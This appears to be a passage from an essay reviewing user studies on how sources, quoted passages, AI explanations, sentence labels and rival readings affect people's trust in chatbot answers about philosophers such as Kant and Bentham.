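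People clicked on a source in 26% of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never clicked. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked got the answer right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't click and 19.5% when there were no sources. If the clickers would otherwise have done no better than anyone else, clicking accounts for a little over half of the benefit of sources. Kim and colleagues suggest that sources may also encourage slower, more careful thinking, which could explain some of the rest.

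Whether a chatbot should add an explanation to its sources depends on how often it is right. Theta was right 50% of the time, and people got slightly more answers right with sources alone (52.6%) than with both sources and an explanation (51.5%). If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would get 69% right with sources alone and 74% with both. The two displays would work equally well if the AI were right about 57% of the time. A chatbot that is usually right about what Kant wrote should therefore explain its answers, but the case for explaining extrapolations is weaker.

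Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Brazil had more than two-thirds of South America's population, but the figures given worked out to about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. But none of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the study can't show whether contradictions also make people reject right answers. That could easily happen with claims about thinkers. An accurate answer might include both Kant's view in the 1770s, which allowed some untruths, and his view in 1797, which allowed none. A reader who missed the dates could mistake his change of mind for the chatbot's error.

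### Passages beside the claim

People often don't check an answer's links, even when asked to judge its accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 undergraduates judged the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The rates of hovering over references and clicking on them were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12%. Twelve students are too few for precise estimates, but the low rates fit the larger studies.

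Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, put the evidence on the same screen as the AI's verdict. Their 208 participants saw claims from fact-checking websites and decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. They could open two evidence documents with a click each. 64% of participants opened both for every claim, and only three people opened none. Convenience probably explains much of why people opened these documents more often than they open links, though the fact-checking task may also have made them more careful.

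Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. Every group had access to the evidence, so its contribution to that gap is unknown. Some groups also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. These explanations didn't significantly change how often people used the verdict, but they made people less likely to open all the evidence (55–57% did, compared with 83% without an explanation).

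*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared passages more directly with full articles and AI explanations. In the study, 162 people checked an AI's answers about three articles on animal conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the AI's answer, and a third had only an explanation written by a language model that the researchers had told to justify the answer.

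The researchers report overall accuracy and how often people accepted the AI's answers. If people accepted a share r of the right answers and w of the wrong ones, then:

acceptance = 0.7r + 0.3w

accuracy = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − w)

Solving these equations gives the estimates in the last two columns.

| Material for checking | Time per correct judgement | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
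|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 91% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 84% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 98% | 60% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but overreliance differed greatly. People with the AI explanation accepted nearly every answer, including most of the wrong ones. The passages made people a little more sceptical of both right and wrong answers, so the gap in acceptance between right and wrong answers was about 65 points, the same as with the full article. The benefit of the passages was the time they saved.

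This experiment favours the passages because Irons and colleagues excluded people who didn't open the material, so the results show how well passages work for those who read them. Passages also seemed to work less well for answers that summarised or combined several points. Accuracy on these answers was lower with passages than with the full article, although the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Most interpretations of Kant are answers of this kind, because they depend on several passages and often on more than one book.

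A chatbot making a claim about the record should quote the sentence from Kant's 1797 essay instead of just naming the essay. Quoting helps less when the chatbot extrapolates from the essay to undercover policing, because at most an attentive reader will notice that the passage doesn't mention it.

### Answers that experts have vetted

*Lighthouse* describes a chatbot for the University of South Carolina's civil rights archives, starting with the papers of the journalist John Henry McCray. Its hybrid version combines a language model with a store of answers that experts have written or reviewed. The chatbot gives the model's answer if the question seems low-risk and the answer seems reliable. Otherwise it uses the store. In the published example, only the stored answer has citations. If that holds generally, a citation in this system is evidence of accuracy, because it shows that experts wrote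 or reviewed the answer.

The team includes historians and librarians, and the paper explains why historians resist the idea of a single "ground truth". They expect later scholars to revise their accounts, and they think seemingly opposite perspectives can both be true, so a good answer may have to work through the tension between them. Professional standards also require historians to look at the original documents, however good the chatbot's summary is.

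Yet the team needed reference answers to evaluate the chatbot. For subjective questions, three history graduate students answered independently, a scholar merged their answers, and another expert scored the result. One question was whether it had been necessary for McCray to organise the Progressive Democratic Party, which he co-founded in 1944 to increase Black political participation. One student wrote "Not necessary, but effective." The merged short answer begins "Yes", calls the party essential and leaves out the disagreement. The expert gave it 3 for accuracy and gave a longer version 5, though that version leaves out the disagreement too.

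The evaluation used 50 factual questions and 10 subjective ones. Software measured how closely each version's answers resembled the reference answers, using the short form for the subjective questions. On the factual questions, the version that only retrieved stored answers did best, which is unsurprising because the researchers had trained it on the evaluation questions.

Textual similarity is also a poor measure of accuracy. One of the six measures, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of words two texts share by the number of distinct words across both. "Kant would have condemned undercover policing" and "Kant would not have condemned undercover policing" have opposite meanings but share six of seven words, so they score 86%.

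The researchers didn't measure users' trust, and they left presenting several perspectives to future work. Vetting also can't cover questions nobody has anticipated, and most extrapolations would come from those questions.

### Labelling every sentence

A chatbot could label each sentence as record, interpretation or extrapolation. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with 26 researchers. Its interface splits an AI's answer and the source papers into separate claims, then marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support and claims in the papers that the answer leaves out. Participants edited AI-written text with this interface and with ordinary citations.

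Participants trusted the AI less after using PaperTrail, but how much of its text they kept and how confident they were in their edited versions didn't change significantly. They liked the idea of a detailed breakdown, but it cluttered the screen and made the system harder to use under time pressure.

It isn't clear whether lower trust was an improvement, because the trust was in the AI as a whole, not in particular claims. The measure of editing is also crude. It counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, adjusted for length. Changing "Kant would have opposed it" to "Kant might have opposed it" takes five substitutions, so someone could correct the worst overstatement in a long answer and hardly change the score.

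PaperTrail's marks show whether a source supports a claim. Labels for answers about thinkers would show what kind of claim each sentence makes, which is harder to decide and easier for readers to misunderstand:

| Sentence | Correct label | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kant's main objection to spies was that they destroy trust between states | Interpretation | The chatbot labels it "record" because Kant does mention trust |
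| Kant had defended his 1797 view in print before | Record | The reader takes "record" to mean "true", but the claim is false |
| Since Kant's objection to spies was about trust between states, he would have allowed undercover policing | Interpretation, then extrapolation | The chatbot gives the whole sentence one label |

Even fairly accurate labels would make readers overestimate some claims more than they would without labels. Suppose 80 of 100 sentences report the record and are right 95% of the time, while the other 20 are extrapolations and are right 40% of the time. Without labels, a reader who knew only the average would give every sentence an 84% chance of being right. Suppose the chatbot then labels everything correctly except 5 extrapolations, which it marks as record. A reader who knew how reliable each kind of claim was would judge the other 15 extrapolations correctly, but would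 give those 5 a 95% chance of being right, overestimating them by 55 percentage points instead of 44.

Labelling only interpretations and extrapolations would reduce the clutter. But readers might then assume that every unlabelled sentence came from the record, much as people judged news headlines without warnings to be more accurate. A visible "record" label has a similar risk, because it looks as if someone has checked the sentence. Linking the label to an exact quotation would reduce that risk by letting readers check the sentence themselves.

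### Quoting the strongest contrary passage

A chatbot could also quote the passage that counts most heavily against its claim. If the claim is that Bentham was vegan, this would be the passage in the same footnote where he defends eating animals. The quotation adds little reading, often just a sentence or two, though old prose can be hard to follow out of context.

None of the experiments above tested what helps readers separate the record from speculation. The nearest evidence is that people accepted fewer wrong answers when Theta's explanations contradicted those answers, which suggests that readers notice conflicting material when it is presented to them. Irons and colleagues also cite work on explanations that argue both for and against a claim. Such explanations may reduce overreliance but don't eliminate it.

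The main risk is that a contrary passage will lower trust in accurate claims too. "In 1797 Kant held that truthfulness is an unconditional duty" is accurate, but a remark from his lectures of the 1770s could make it look doubtful. Giving the date of each passage would help. An experimenter should test contrary passages on both accurate and inaccurate claims. If the test used only inaccurate claims, anything that made readers more suspicious would look like a success.

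It may also be hard for a chatbot to find the right passage. A search for paragraphs that resemble the claim, like the one in the conservation experiment, could miss an objection worded differently. A language model asked to find an objection may produce one even if no good one exists. The model's explanations in that experiment sometimes identified a wrong answer as wrong, but people who read them still accepted most of the wrong answers. A model instructed to object could be just as persuasive against a sound claim.

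### Presenting rival readings

For disputed interpretations, a chatbot could give the main readings and say who holds them, instead of merging them as the McCray answers did. Early AI search engines often presented only one side. Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024), in *Search Engines in an AI Era*, watched 21 people with technical expertise use You.com, Perplexity or Bing's chatbot alongside Google, then tested the three AI systems automatically on 303 questions. The systems often cited sources inaccurately, as the participants had also noticed. Between 50% and 80% of their answers to charged debate questions were one-sided and agreed with the slant of the question. Perplexity's answers were the longest but no more balanced. A similarly one-sided chatbot would answer "Why would Bentham be a vegan?" with reasons why he would.

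Of the three proposals, rival readings take the most time to read, since each needs a fair summary and some indication of the evidence for it. None of these studies tested whether presenting rival readings helps readers calibrate their trust in claims about thinkers. It could usefully make readers less confident in a poor reading, but it could also lead them to decide that any reading is as good as another.

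A chatbot could also misrepresent the state of the debate. If nine in ten specialists accepted one reading, presenting two without mentioning this would suggest an even split. The chatbot might also attribute a reading to a scholar who rejects it, or invent a dispute about something the record settles. Many extrapolations have no published readings, so a chatbot required to present two might make them up.

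But rival readings can help when a claim extends a thinker's views to a new case, because they show which interpretation the claim depends on. For example, a reader who sees both accounts of why Kant objected to spies can tell that the passage about spies doesn't settle what he would think of undercover policing.
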